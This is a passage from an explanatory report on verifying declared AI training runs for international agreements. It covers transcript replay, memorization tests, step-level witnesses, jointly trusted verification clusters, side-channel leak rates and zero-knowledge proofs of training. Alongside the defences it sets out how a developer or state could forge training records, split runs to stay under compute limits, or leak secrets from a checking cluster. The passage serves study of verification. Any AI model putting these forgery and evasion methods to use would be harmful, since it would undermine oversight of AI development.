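A neutral cluster may also divide the model differently than the Prover did. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) found that a model's results change when developers split its matrices over a different number of GPUs. Even a cluster that gives the same results every time could therefore get different results from the original run.

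Running on different types of chip adds further discrepancies. Donaghy and colleagues explain that when calculating a × b + c, one chip may round once and another twice. Some chips treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different chips, so two runs diverge immediately.

### What exact repetition costs

Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training, such as finding faults in hardware and software. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training, which gives identical results each time, as an increasingly standard practice in industry. Its method makes the deterministic attention calculation up to 1.28 times faster.

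Two developers report low overhead. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses deterministic programs throughout its latest model. Its own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes "minimal performance overhead", though that phrase gives no percentage. Thinking Machines Lab makes its training software and the software that runs the model produce identical numbers. A blog post by jianyuh (2026), *Native Interaction Models*, puts the reported overhead at less than 5%.

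Running models repeatably added much more overhead a year earlier. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an overhead of 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's original method and 34% for an improved version. By November 2026, *Detent* (2026) had matched training and inference exactly at close to normal speed.

These developments make a tolerance of zero more realistic than it was in 2023, but both companies use the method within their own systems. An outsider replaying the training would also need the same type of chip, matching software and the same order of additions between GPUs.

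Making a run exactly repeatable on different types of hardware still slows training considerably. Donaghy and colleagues made every step of their run exactly repeatable on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple chips by fixing the order of every addition and making all chips follow the same rounding rules. Their training was about five times slower than an optimised version without this guarantee. Few Provers would accept that slowdown, so a neutral cluster with the Prover's own type of chip looks more practical.

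Exact repetition also lets the Prover record every step using little storage. A 32-byte hash of the weights after each of 900,000 steps would total 29 MB. The Verifier could re-run training from the nearest checkpoint and compare its hash after every step with the Prover's. Donaghy and colleagues published such hashes, but computing them took about six seconds per step because their software first copied the data from the GPUs to the host. They expect hashing on the GPU to remove nearly all of this delay.

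### What the Verifier needs to prove

Shavit calls the full task Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It requires a set of rules R for how the Prover trains and keeps records, and a test V that the Verifier applies to the transcript T and the resulting weights W_t. The test should almost always accept a true transcript:

Pr[V(T, W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ₁

for some small δ₁, which is the permitted false-reject rate for the transcript as a whole. A false transcript T′ = {M′, D′, W′} must differ substantially from the true one. Its data differ by at least δ₃, counted in added and removed examples, or its settings differ by at least δ₄ on some measure, or both.

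Two further terms describe how good a protocol is. It is J-efficient if the test takes no more than J time. It is F-hard if no method A that takes less than F time can turn the true transcript into a false one that satisfies

Pr[V(A(T), W_t) = accept] > 1 − δ₂.

A Verifier wants J to be small, perhaps 1% of the cost of the original run, and F to be many times that cost.

The condition for F-hardness seems too weak as printed. If δ₂ is 0.01, it rules out only those low-compute forgeries that pass more than 99% of the time. It would allow one that passed 98% of the time, although no Verifier could rely on such a test. Choi and colleagues use a stricter condition in their related definition for training data, where the Verifier must reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, every forgery that an adversary could feasibly compute. With the same δ₂, such a forgery can pass at most 1% of the time.

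Proof-of-Learning has a weaker requirement because it assumes a weaker adversary, a thief who has the final weights and perhaps the training data, but not the data's order or the checkpoints. The Prover in Shavit's scheme carried out the real run and has its entire transcript T, which is why A takes T as input. The Prover can therefore alter the real transcript instead of inventing one.

The Prover may also be willing to spend more than a thief would. Proof-of-Learning succeeds if forging a transcript costs at least as much as training the model, since a thief could then simply train a model. A Prover hiding a forbidden run may be willing to pay for both the run and the forgery. The example run costs about $56 million, so a $60 million forgery would be too expensive for the thief but not for a Prover with $120 million to spend on the run and its concealment.

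Shavit left the search for a provably secure and efficient protocol to future work. Choi and colleagues offer practical tests but do not prove that these are sufficient. Forgeries have passed the original checks even for Proof-of-Learning, which is the easier problem.

### How many segments to repeat

Suppose that a fraction q of the segments in a transcript is false and the Verifier repeats n segments at random. If replay always exposes a false segment, the chance of catching at least one is

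1 − (1 − q)^n.

The calculation is the same as for sampling chips. The table shows the results for the example run, which has 900 segments of 1,000 steps each. The last two columns assume that the Verifier never re-runs a segment more than once.

| False segments | Chance of detection with 20 replays | Replays for a 90% chance | Share of the run repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 (50%) | over 99.9% | 4 | 0.4% |
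| 90 (10%) | 88% | 22 | 2.4% |
| 9 (1%) | 18% | 203 | 23% |
| 1 (0.1%) | 2% | 810 | 90% |

Nguyen and colleagues derived the same formula for segments that a trainer had entirely made up. It roughly matched their measurements, though their models had at most 500,000 weights. The formula holds only if the trainer commits to the transcript before learning which segments the Verifier will choose. Verification also takes more computing if several parties repeat each segment. *OVIG* has a committee repeat them, which adds 14.3% to the computing required for training.

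Spot checks are likely to catch falsehoods spread through much of the transcript, but they can easily miss those concentrated in a few segments. A single segment in the example covers 50 billion tokens, enough to hold a large amount of forbidden data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments. Donaghy and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing their whole transcript, so that many volunteers can each check a few steps and together cover the entire run. A Prover that wants to keep its data and weights secret cannot publish its transcript this way.

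A Prover could also evade a limit on training compute by using one false segment to stand in for a long stretch of training that it leaves out. All the other segments would still pass. However, the weights would usually appear to change much more in the false segment than in its neighbours. Choi and colleagues, following Jia and colleagues, therefore suggest that the Verifier first re-run the segments with unusually large changes, in addition to any it picks at random.

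## Whether a false training record could pass

A false transcript can deceive the Verifier in two ways. It may describe training that could have produced the snapshot's weights but is not what the Prover ran, or it may contain checkpoints that the declared training never produced. Choi and colleagues therefore set two requirements. Uniqueness means that the Prover cannot find a second acceptable transcript, with different data, whose training would actually produce the same weights. Faithfulness means that the declared training produced the declared checkpoints.

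The simplest way to violate uniqueness is to claim that the snapshot shows the model's random starting weights. The transcript then contains no training steps, so segment re-execution has nothing to repeat. A Prover could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. For example, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOPs could be reported as four runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, all below a limit of 10^26. All four would pass re-execution, because the training they describe did take place.

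A Prover violates faithfulness if it makes up checkpoints, for example by blending early and late weights so that the model seems to change gradually. The Verifier would expose any made-up segment it re-executes, but it has enough compute to re-execute only a few. It therefore needs tests that use less compute and cover the whole run.

### Fixing the starting point and the data order

To prevent false starting points, Shavit would require every run to begin with weights from a publicly known pseudorandom generator. The generator turns a short seed into numbers that look random, and anyone who has the seed can recompute them. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion starting points, and the weights of a trained model will not be among them.

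Choi and colleagues go further and derive the seed from the training data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ joins the hashes end to end. The Prover chooses s_rand, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. One generator turns s into the starting weights and another turns it into the order of the data. If the Prover changes a single bit of the training data, the starting weights and the data order both change completely.

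A seed that depends on the data also protects against manufactured examples. Researchers have forged Proof-of-Learning transcripts with examples that push the weights in a chosen direction, but to make such an example, the forger has to know what the weights will be when the model trains on it. Because the seed determines the starting weights, the Prover must choose all its examples before those weights exist. Choi and colleagues know of no way to make examples that push the weights towards a target whatever their current values.

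A Prover could still try one seed after another, hoping that an honest run on harmless data ends at the right weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an impractical number of attempts. If two units in a hidden layer swap places along with their connections, the network behaves exactly as before, but its list of weights is different. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000! such arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits, and training from a random start is equally likely to end in any of them. The argument depends on the weights being far apart in most of these arrangements, which nobody has proved for networks in general. The argument fails for models with a single linear layer, which end up near the same weights from any starting point.

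A strict rule about starting points would also forbid ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from an already trained model. The Verifier could allow fine-tuning if its transcript links to the earlier model's transcript, and then add together the compute used for both. If the earlier model is public but has no transcript, the Verifier could at least compare the declared starting weights with the published file.

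### Commitments and secret tests

Shavit suggests that the Prover also commit to its settings and data before training begins. The chip's firmware would log a hash of this commitment to prove that it was made before the snapshot. When the Prover commits, it does not know what weights the snapshot will capture, so it can't prepare a false record that ends with those weights. If it commits to a harmless run and then carries out a forbidden one, the snapshot will not fit the record.

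Few developers choose every training example months in advance. Choi and colleagues allow for data that arrive in stages, with a new seed for each stage. Each stage must contain enough examples that the Prover cannot try all the possible orders.

The Verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The Prover then has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the Verifier will run, and Shavit thinks this uncertainty may deter cheating even if no single test is reliable. But the tests will run on the Prover's confidential data and weights, and a cautious Prover will want to inspect any program that reads them. A test may therefore not stay secret for long, especially between states, so it is safer to judge each test as if the Prover knew it.

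### What a model remembers of recent data

Choi and colleagues based their main test of faithfulness on the fact that models briefly remember the examples they have just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure memorization as

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d).

Loss is the model's error, and held-out data are examples the Prover kept out of training. The seed determines which examples are held out, so the Prover cannot pick convenient ones.

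Suppose that before a training segment, the model has a loss of 3.01 on held-out text and 3.00 on an example from that segment. Afterwards, the losses are 3.00 and 2.92. Memorization of the example, measured as the held-out loss minus the example's loss, has risen from 0.01 to 0.08. The subtraction removes the model's general improvement, which lowers the loss on all text, and leaves only what the model learned about that example.

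Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the current batch, which leaves a trace of that data. Later steps adjust the weights for other batches and gradually erase the trace. Memorization of an example therefore peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, then declines. Later evidence for this comes from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which found that language models memorize more of the data from late in training, and that their outputs contain detectable traces of the order in which they were trained on the data.

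The Verifier can use this to check the declared data order. It takes examples that supposedly came just before a checkpoint and counts how many show a larger rise in memorization than the median training example. If the declared order is false, about half will, and the probability that 70 or more out of 100 do is about 1 in 25,000.

A related test detects a Prover that trained on less data than it declared, perhaps to skip required safety training. The Verifier ranks held-out examples by their rise in memorization and finds the level below which the lowest 10% fall. If the Prover skipped the whole segment, about 10% of the declared examples should fall below that level too. If only 2% do, the Prover skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of the segment. Because this is an upper limit, a high value is a reason to repeat the segment but doesn't prove cheating.

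These tests take little compute because calculating a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step. Choi and colleagues sample 1% of the data and need about four loss calculations per sampled example, which comes to 1.3% of the compute used for training. For the $56 million example run, that would cost about $750,000.

### The experiments of 2023

The GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues covered 8.8 billion tokens of web text and produced 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1 billion weights and whose developers released the exact data order. The full procedure combines the cheap tests with re-execution:

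1. The Verifier derives the seed from the data and checks the starting weights and the data order.
2. For every segment, it runs the memorization tests, checks that the loss on held-out data changes smoothly, and compares the distance the weights moved with the distance in neighbouring segments.
3. It re-runs every segment that looks suspicious, along with some that it picks at random.

The memorization tests exposed several kinds of false record. When a transcript switched from one GPT-2 run to another after the ninth checkpoint, the weights jumped, and the model showed no memorization of the data from before the switch. Artificial checkpoints made by blending weights could have a normal-looking loss, but they did not show the usual memorization of the latest data, and a 1% sample was enough to detect this. The test for skipped data distinguished honest segments from those missing as little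 as 5% of their data, though it did not work well on the smallest Pythia model.

Memorization tests can't detect added data, because the Verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. It has to find the affected segment and repeat its training. When the researchers added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights moved unusually far, which would have drawn the Verifier's attention. Smaller additions to a few segments could escape notice.

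This gap matters more for some rules than for others. In the example run, 1% of one 1,000-step segment is 500 million tokens, or about 0.001% of the run's data. That amount makes almost no difference to a limit on training compute, but 500 million tokens of code that exploits security flaws could seriously undermine a ban on such data. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure can't detect small changes made directly to the weights, and that a combination of cheats might defeat tests that catch each one separately.

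### Checking individual steps during training

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, collect evidence while the model trains, not afterwards. They want researchers to be able to prove which data they used without anyone having to repeat the whole run. Their software works alongside the training program:

1. Before each step, it records a sketch of the weights (a short summary), a fingerprint of the optimizer state and a hash of the data batch.
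2. After the step, it records the new sketch and fingerprint. These must match the values at the start of the next step, so the trainer cannot slip in extra training between two recorded steps.
3. A draw that the trainer cannot predict selects about 1% of the steps. The software immediately repeats each of these and compares the results.

To make the sketch, the software multiplies each matrix of weights by a fixed, much narrower random matrix and hashes the result. For example, a row of 1,000 weights might become 10 numbers. A change to the row can leave all 10 numbers the same, but only if it alters at least 11 weights. A trainer who wants to hide a change from the sketch therefore has to spread it over more weights, which makes the change easier to find when the software repeats the step and compares one randomly chosen weight directly.

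This guarantee is very weak for the smallest hidden changes. In a model with a billion weights, comparing one weight at random would find one of 11 altered weights about once in 90 million tries. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a model with 100 million weights without changing its sketch, and the sketch detected every attempt they report.

Training on undeclared data is much easier to detect, because it normally changes the optimizer state, which the software compares in full whenever it repeats a step. If each false step has a 1% chance of being one of those, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is

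1 − 0.99^k.

This gives 63% for 100 false steps, 95% for 300 and over 99.99% for 1,000. In the example run, 1,000 false steps fill one segment. A Verifier who later re-runs 20 of the 900 segments would have only a 2% chance of picking that one, even though this repeats more than twice as many steps in total. Checking steps scattered over the whole run works much better against concentrated cheating, but it has to happen during training, while the state before each step is still available. Afterwards, the Verifier would have to re-run training from the last checkpoint before each selected step.

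The checking software therefore runs on the trainer's own machine, where the Verifier has to trust it. Liu and Sharma scramble the most sensitive part of its code to make it hard to understand, and assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. Their formal proofs rely on stronger protection from a cryptographic proof that the software ran correctly, but their fast version does not use one. Scrambled code may be enough for a public ranking of research models, but it would be a weak defence against a state that controls the machine and can hire experts to reverse-engineer the code. Snapshot firmware might perform the same checks from inside the chip, but it would have to do far more than save an occasional copy of the weights.

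The method also relies on other safeguards for uniqueness. Liu and Sharma make no claim about where the starting weights came from, because they want to support fine-tuning. A Prover could therefore start with weights from a forbidden run and obtain a valid certificate for the last few steps. The Verifier would still need the rule about seeds or a record of the earlier model. A Prover could also hide information in the training program, so the software records the compiled program's size to rule out one that contains a large dataset.

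Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. On two H100s, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Using 19% more chip time would add over $10 million to the cost of the $56 million run. That increase is close to the 20% overhead that Shavit expected Provers to resist.

### Small changes that a distance can miss

Choi and colleagues compare an original segment with its repetition by measuring the total distance between their weights. *OVIG* tested how much targeted manipulation could pass this kind of check. Its simulated attacker knew the checking rule and, alongside the normal training, pushed as hard as the rule allowed to change the model's answer in 100 selected cases.

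Without a check, the attacker changed 86% of the selected answers in Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. A check on the distance between weights blocked every change when it ran after every training step. With 10 steps between checks, 5% of the changes succeeded, rising to 13% with 100 steps and 100% with 2,000. Longer intervals gave the attacker more room because honest repetitions of the training also drift further apart.

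With a memorization test, 86% of the changes still succeeded, which is no better than with no check. This is not a fair trial of the whole 2023 procedure, which also re-runs segments, but it confirms that memorization shows whether a model saw the declared data, not whether the Prover also did something else.

*OVIG*'s own test, which compares gradients, blocked every change, even with 2,000 steps between checks. It also detected every simulated shortcut, such as leaving out a tenth of each batch or secretly using lower precision.

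These tests involved fine-tuning only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, along with some smaller models. *OVIG* also depends on honest measurements of the normal range and on a deposit that the trainer loses if it cheats. The deposit may deter a company that sells training services, but it would hardly deter a state that wants a forbidden model. Still, the results suggest that a Verifier who repeats 1,000 steps at a time should not rely on total distance alone. This matters most for rules on data or safety training, where a small change can defeat the rule's purpose.

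Nguyen and colleagues examined whether a Verifier could avoid re-execution by checking statistics from each training step, such as the average size of the gradient. They trained 2,700 small networks, some honestly and some with altered gradients, wrong labels or made-up stretches of training. They simulated the made-up stretches by copying genuine statistics from earlier in the run and adding a little noise. Given one honest run and one partly made-up run, three statistical detectors ranked the partly made-up one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

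Re-execution caught most of these runs. Repeating 10 segments missed 31–47% of runs with a tenth of their training made up, 2–4% of those with three tenths made up, and none of those with half made up. The whole system wrongly rejected 0–4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cheats caught with the share of accusations that were correct, was 0.906–0.976 out of 1.

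One made-up segment passed even though the Verifier repeated it. The cheat had computed the first 35 of the segment's 50 steps honestly, so the error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65 for that network. The Verifier had set the tolerance that high because honest repetitions varied so much, which is another reason to prefer training that repeats exactly.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the segments must form one continuous run. Otherwise, a Prover could present genuine segments from one run and the final weights of another. The Verifier prevents this by checking that each segment starts with exactly the weights that ended the previous one, which requires only hashes.

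### The distance to frontier runs

These experiments are all far smaller than the training runs the proposal is meant to cover. The table compares them with a model of a trillion weights.

| Work | Largest model in the tests | How many times larger a trillion-weight model is |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | 500 |
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | 1,000 |
| *OVIG*, attack tests | 24.9 million trained weights in a model of 4 billion | 40,000, counting trained weights |
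| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 weights | 2 million |

The gap in compute is even wider. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOPs. One H100 at full speed could do that in under two hours. A run of 10^26 FLOPs uses about 15 million times as much compute.

Some of the tests may be easier on larger models. Choi and colleagues found that the trace of recent data became clearer as models grew. In the smallest Pythia model, it faded towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less, but it remained clear in the largest. Other parts of the verification could become harder. Liu and Sharma measured their method's overhead on two GPUs, while the example run uses nearly 13,000, and a tolerance that suits one GPU may not suit thousands that exchange results. A developer could study these engineering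 questions on a real large run without any treaty in place.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks that a grader scores. The Prover can't hash these attempts before training, because they don't exist yet. Choi and colleagues therefore say their uniqueness defence doesn't apply here, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to reinforcement learning.

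If the transcript contains the attempts and their scores, the neutral cluster can still check the updates by re-executing the training steps and comparing the weights. But this provides no evidence that the attempts are genuine. A Prover that can write "attempts" after seeing the current weights can again manufacture data, which the seed was supposed to prevent.

The Prover could commit in advance to everything that produces the attempts, including the tasks, the graders, the starting weights and the seeds for the model's random choices. If the software gives exactly the same results each time it runs, these would determine every attempt, and the Verifier could regenerate a sample. Developers have recently made training and text generation match exactly, but many tasks also involve tools, such as a code interpreter or a web search, whose results may change. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes one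 way to handle this, which is to keep an attempt for training only if its tools ran in isolation and the developers can reconstruct its initial state and rerun the grader. The purpose is to separate technical failures from the model's mistakes, but a Verifier would need much the same conditions.

Modern training methods complicate the record further. Some attempts take far longer than others, so developers may pause the unfinished ones, update the model, and let the new version continue. In *RollVerify* (2026), a single attempt can contain segments from several versions of the model, so a transcript would have to record which version produced each part. Developers may not keep all those versions. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a model trained on computers in many places, used servers that stored only the last five sets of weights. The Verifier would have to recompute a missing version from the nearest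 checkpoint before checking any attempt that used it.

Projects that accept attempts from strangers' computers already need a way to check where the attempts came from. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a method that compresses the 32 largest values from the model's internal state at each token into a 4-byte code. A checker with the right weights can run the text through the model and compare the codes, with some tolerance for differences between chips. For 30 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the codes would total 1.2 TB, a tenth of one checkpoint of a trillion-weight model.

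The codes are meant to expose attempts from outdated or altered weights. By themselves, they seem to show only which weights processed the text. They don't show that the model wrote it, since anyone could run their own text through the same weights. A Verifier would also have to check that the model was likely to choose those words, or regenerate them from the seed. It would need to see the discarded attempts too, because a Prover could steer training by choosing which ones to keep. For now, the evidence for uniqueness is much weaker in reinforcement learning than in training on a fixed dataset.

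### When the Verifier has only one shard

Most of the tests above compare complete sets of weights, but a snapshot contains only one shard, perhaps 5 billion weights out of a trillion. The Prover could look for a false transcript that reproduces this shard but produces different weights everywhere else.

Shavit suspects that this is about as hard as forging a transcript for the complete model, for three reasons:

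- If the Prover presents the shard as a small model of its own, it needs a believable training history for that model. Its real transcript does not contain one, because the shard developed as part of a larger network.
- If the Prover reuses the shard's real history, it has to invent data that would have sent the same signals into the shard at every step, while the loss still falls in a normal way.
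- If the Prover invents the layers around the shard, those layers need a valid history too, and must produce the right signals at the same time.

The argument assumes that the shard contains weights from more than one linear layer, which depends on how the developer divides the model. Some methods give each chip several whole layers or a slice of every layer. Others cut the weights into equal pieces regardless of layer, so a piece may come from a single large matrix. This matters because single-layer models are the exception to Choi and colleagues' argument about random starting points. Many starting points lead such a model to the same weights, so it may have many possible histories. A Verifier could avoid the problem by requiring developers to store parts of several layers on each chip, though this might slow some runs down.

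The seed rule makes Shavit's intuition more convincing. Without it, the Prover could choose the other 99.5% of the weights freely to make the shard fit. The rule limits the Prover to choosing the data, the settings and a short number, and training then determines the weights. Those weights must include 5 billion values that match the snapshot within a small tolerance. This protection is weaker in reinforcement learning, where the Prover can still influence the data during training.

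More snapshots would also help the Verifier. At the sampling rate for a stock of 20 million chips, inspectors get on average less than one chip from the example run each month, so they may start with a single chip. Its other snapshots show the same part of the model at different times, and a false transcript has to fit them all. If the transcript describes a model spread over many chips, the Verifier can ask which chips held the other shards and inspect some of them. A Prover that invented the rest of the model would then have to explain snapshots it did not choose. If the Prover claims that the model fitted on one chip, it has to produce a complete history for that small model.

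Shavit offers this as an intuition, without a proof or experiment. Researchers could test it on a small scale with the models Choi and colleagues used, by giving a forger the full transcript and asking for a different transcript that matches only one shard.

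## Checking the records without revealing secrets

To test a transcript, someone has to run the Prover's code on its data, starting from its weights. Developers guard all three closely. At two bytes per weight, the trillion weights of the $56 million example run would fit on a single $90 drive, and the Verifier may be a foreign government whose own companies would want a copy. A Prover that expected inspectors to read its files would probably refuse the test, and because refusal counts as a sign of guilt, honest developers would look as if they had cheated.

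### The confidential check, step by step

Shavit's solution is to give the Verifier only hashes and let the neutral cluster handle the files:

1. The Prover reports the snapshot hashes from its chips, along with hashes of the matching transcripts. It hashes the settings, each checkpoint and each training example separately. It may also have to disclose how far the weights moved between checkpoints, so that the Verifier can spot unusual segments.
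2. The Verifier chooses which chips to inspect and which segments to test. It also selects whatever else the rule requires, such as a random sample of the training data.
3. At an agreed time, the Verifier gives the cluster the hashes of the chosen items, and the Prover loads the files themselves.
4. The cluster checks the files against the hashes and carries out segment re-execution.
5. The cluster outputs "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.
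6. If the transcript passes, the cluster runs agreed programs to check the rule itself. For example, they might search the sampled data or test the final model on a benchmark.

The hashes in step 1 can reveal whether the training data includes a known text. A hash hides a file that nobody can guess, such as a checkpoint, but much training text comes from public web pages, so a Verifier could hash its own copy of a page and look for a match in the Prover's list. The Prover can prevent this by attaching a secret random number to each example before hashing it.

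Shavit also suggests reducing the cluster's work by having the Verifier ask the Prover for details that only an authentic transcript can supply, such as extra checkpoints between two declared ones. The Prover would recompute these in its own data centre, and the cluster would only check the answers.

### Why a machine trusted by both sides is hard to build

The Verifier must trust the cluster to run the agreed tests and report the true result, and the Prover must trust it to keep no data and reveal only what was agreed. Shavit proposes a cluster with no outside connection and no permanent storage, which a third party could maintain or both sides could oversee.

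Isolation does not guarantee that the chips inside can be trusted. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), advises against trying to build AI chips that two rival states would both trust. Researchers have hidden a backdoor in a chip by changing only the trace chemicals that control how the silicon conducts. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, so inspectors would probably miss it even with an electron microscope.

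Nuclear inspectors similarly need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. One system, CIVET, analyses radiation measurements on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no-go". But according to Cankaya, three decades of such work have produced only very simple electronics that both sides trust. Replaying the example run, by contrast, requires at least 150 H100s just to hold the model and its optimizer state.

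### A cluster that only one side trusts

If the Verifier supplies the cluster, it can trust the results, but the Prover has to assume that the machines are designed to leak its secrets. The Prover can put the machines in a sealed room and limit what physically leaves it.

If the Prover supplies the cluster, its secrets stay on its own hardware, but the result "passed" is weak evidence because the Prover could have programmed the machine to output it. Asking for the hash of the recomputed checkpoint doesn't help, since the Prover already knows which hash it declared. Cankaya describes a partial remedy for untrusted chips, in which a small trusted device sends them only the inputs and compares their outputs with the expected answer, which they don't receive. This works only if nobody has hidden the answers in the untrusted machine beforehand, which is hard to rule out when the Prover built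 it.

A cluster that only the Prover trusts may be enough to verify the simpler claim that a data centre did no frontier training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to show this without revealing confidential information. It relies on the fact that, roughly, ordinary use of a model naturally breaks down into small separate jobs, whereas each step of frontier training depends on the large state left by the one before. The method could support a ban on frontier training at a site, but it can't show whether a declared run used permitted data.

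### What a kilobit per second can carry

The usual estimate is that physical isolation leaks about a kilobit (1,000 bits) per second. It comes from MIRI's three-week survey of published research, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), which concludes that enclosures, jamming and inspections could probably hold hidden communication to single-digit kilobits per second, for less than 1% of the cost of the protected cluster. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take over three years.

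Shorter secrets would get out much sooner:

| Secret | Assumed size | Time at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion one-byte weights | 1 TB | about 250 years |
| Complete training code | 10 MB | 22 hours |
| Code for one new training method | 100 KB | 13 minutes |
| A page of formulas and settings | 3 KB | 24 seconds |

Replaying 1,000 steps of the example run takes almost nine days on 150 H100s. In that time, a leak of one kilobit per second could reveal more than 90 MB. That is about 0.01% of the weights and a far smaller share of the training data, but it could include all of the code.

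MIRI also set its limit for a different purpose, to stop the Prover's own data centre from exchanging hidden traffic. A few kilobits per second are nearly useless for covert training. But in a checking cluster, the Verifier's programmable machines work directly on the Prover's secrets, and Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter. The checking cluster would be much smaller than a data centre, so the two sides could guard it far more strictly, but the kilobit estimate does not show how far they could reduce the leak.

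### Three clusters that check one another

Cankaya proposes combining at least three clusters from different suppliers: one that the Prover trusts, one that the Verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. The clusters sit in an isolated room at the Prover's data centre and receive the same inputs. A result leaves the room only if all of them produce it. This stops the Prover from forcing a false pass and the Verifier's cluster from adding stolen data to the result, because the other side's cluster would produce a different one.

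The parts that both sides must trust are then very simple. Fused glass fibres copy each signal, and either side can examine them under a microscope. The Prover's equipment re-sends the final message at a time the Prover chooses, so the timing reveals nothing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for recording network traffic that also avoids processors both sides must trust.

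A malicious cluster could still send a signal by disagreeing on purpose. Cankaya counts each fault as a one-bit leak and proposes an agreed limit on faults. The leak could be larger, because the choice of which check to spoil also carries information. Spoiling one particular check out of 1,000 can convey about ten bits, so 26 such faults could reveal a 256-bit encryption key.

Honest clusters may also get different results, because different chips round differently. Cankaya proposes that the Prover record its chip type, its software and how it divided the work, so that other machines can reproduce the rounding exactly. This can be slow when those machines have to emulate another type of chip.

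Cankaya thinks the whole installation might fit in three server racks, but replaying large training runs would need more than that. Replaying twenty segments of the example run would take one H100 about 25,700 days. Finishing within 30 days would take about 860 H100s running at full speed, and three separate clusters would need nearly 2,600 in total.

### Proofs that hide their inputs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the shared room unnecessary. It is a piece of data that lets someone check that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. The Prover would produce the proof on its own chips, and the Verifier would check it on its own computer.

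Such proofs depend on the fact that checking a result can be much easier than computing it. Suppose the Prover claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C, and that each table has 16,384 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 16,384³, or about 4.4 trillion, small multiplications. The Verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

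A(Br) = Cr.

This takes 3 × 16,384², or about 800 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

In this test, the Verifier still sees the tables, but a zero-knowledge proof would hide them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the Prover first rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers. It then commits to its data with a short fingerprint, much like a hash, and answers random challenges about the equations. Apart from a negligible chance of error, the answers are consistent only if the hidden numbers satisfy the equations. The answers reveal nothing else about the numbers.

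For a snapshot, the Prover would show that it has weights, data and settings with the reported hashes, and that training with them produces the shard whose hash the chip recorded. The chip's hash would still be essential, because without it the Prover could give a valid proof about a harmless run unrelated to the chip.

### How far proofs of training have come

In 2023, Shavit considered these proofs too slow for training, except for small tasks such as proving the distance between two hashed checkpoints. Xia and colleagues explain that the proofs take so much computation partly because AI chips get their speed from using 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. Doing this for one step of light fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion weights took about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, which fitted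 on an 80 GB chip only because the software processed one layer at a time.

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) developed an early system for proving the training itself, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system took about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. A later system, VeriLoRA, handles language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving each step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. But VeriLoRA covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

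Proofs about running a finished model have improved faster. Xia and colleagues list a 2024 system that took 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. A newer commercial system they list, Attestable, takes 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion weights, partly because it uses a faster chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is harder to prove because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness and carries its state from step to step.

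Liang and colleagues call a proof of the full training process "prohibitively expensive at Transformer scale" (Transformers are the type of network behind current language models). They prove a finished model's performance instead. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token passage, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This method would suit a rule that caps benchmark scores, provided that the committed weights were linked to a snapshot. It would not show how much compute or what data was used to train the model.

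### Proving only randomly chosen steps

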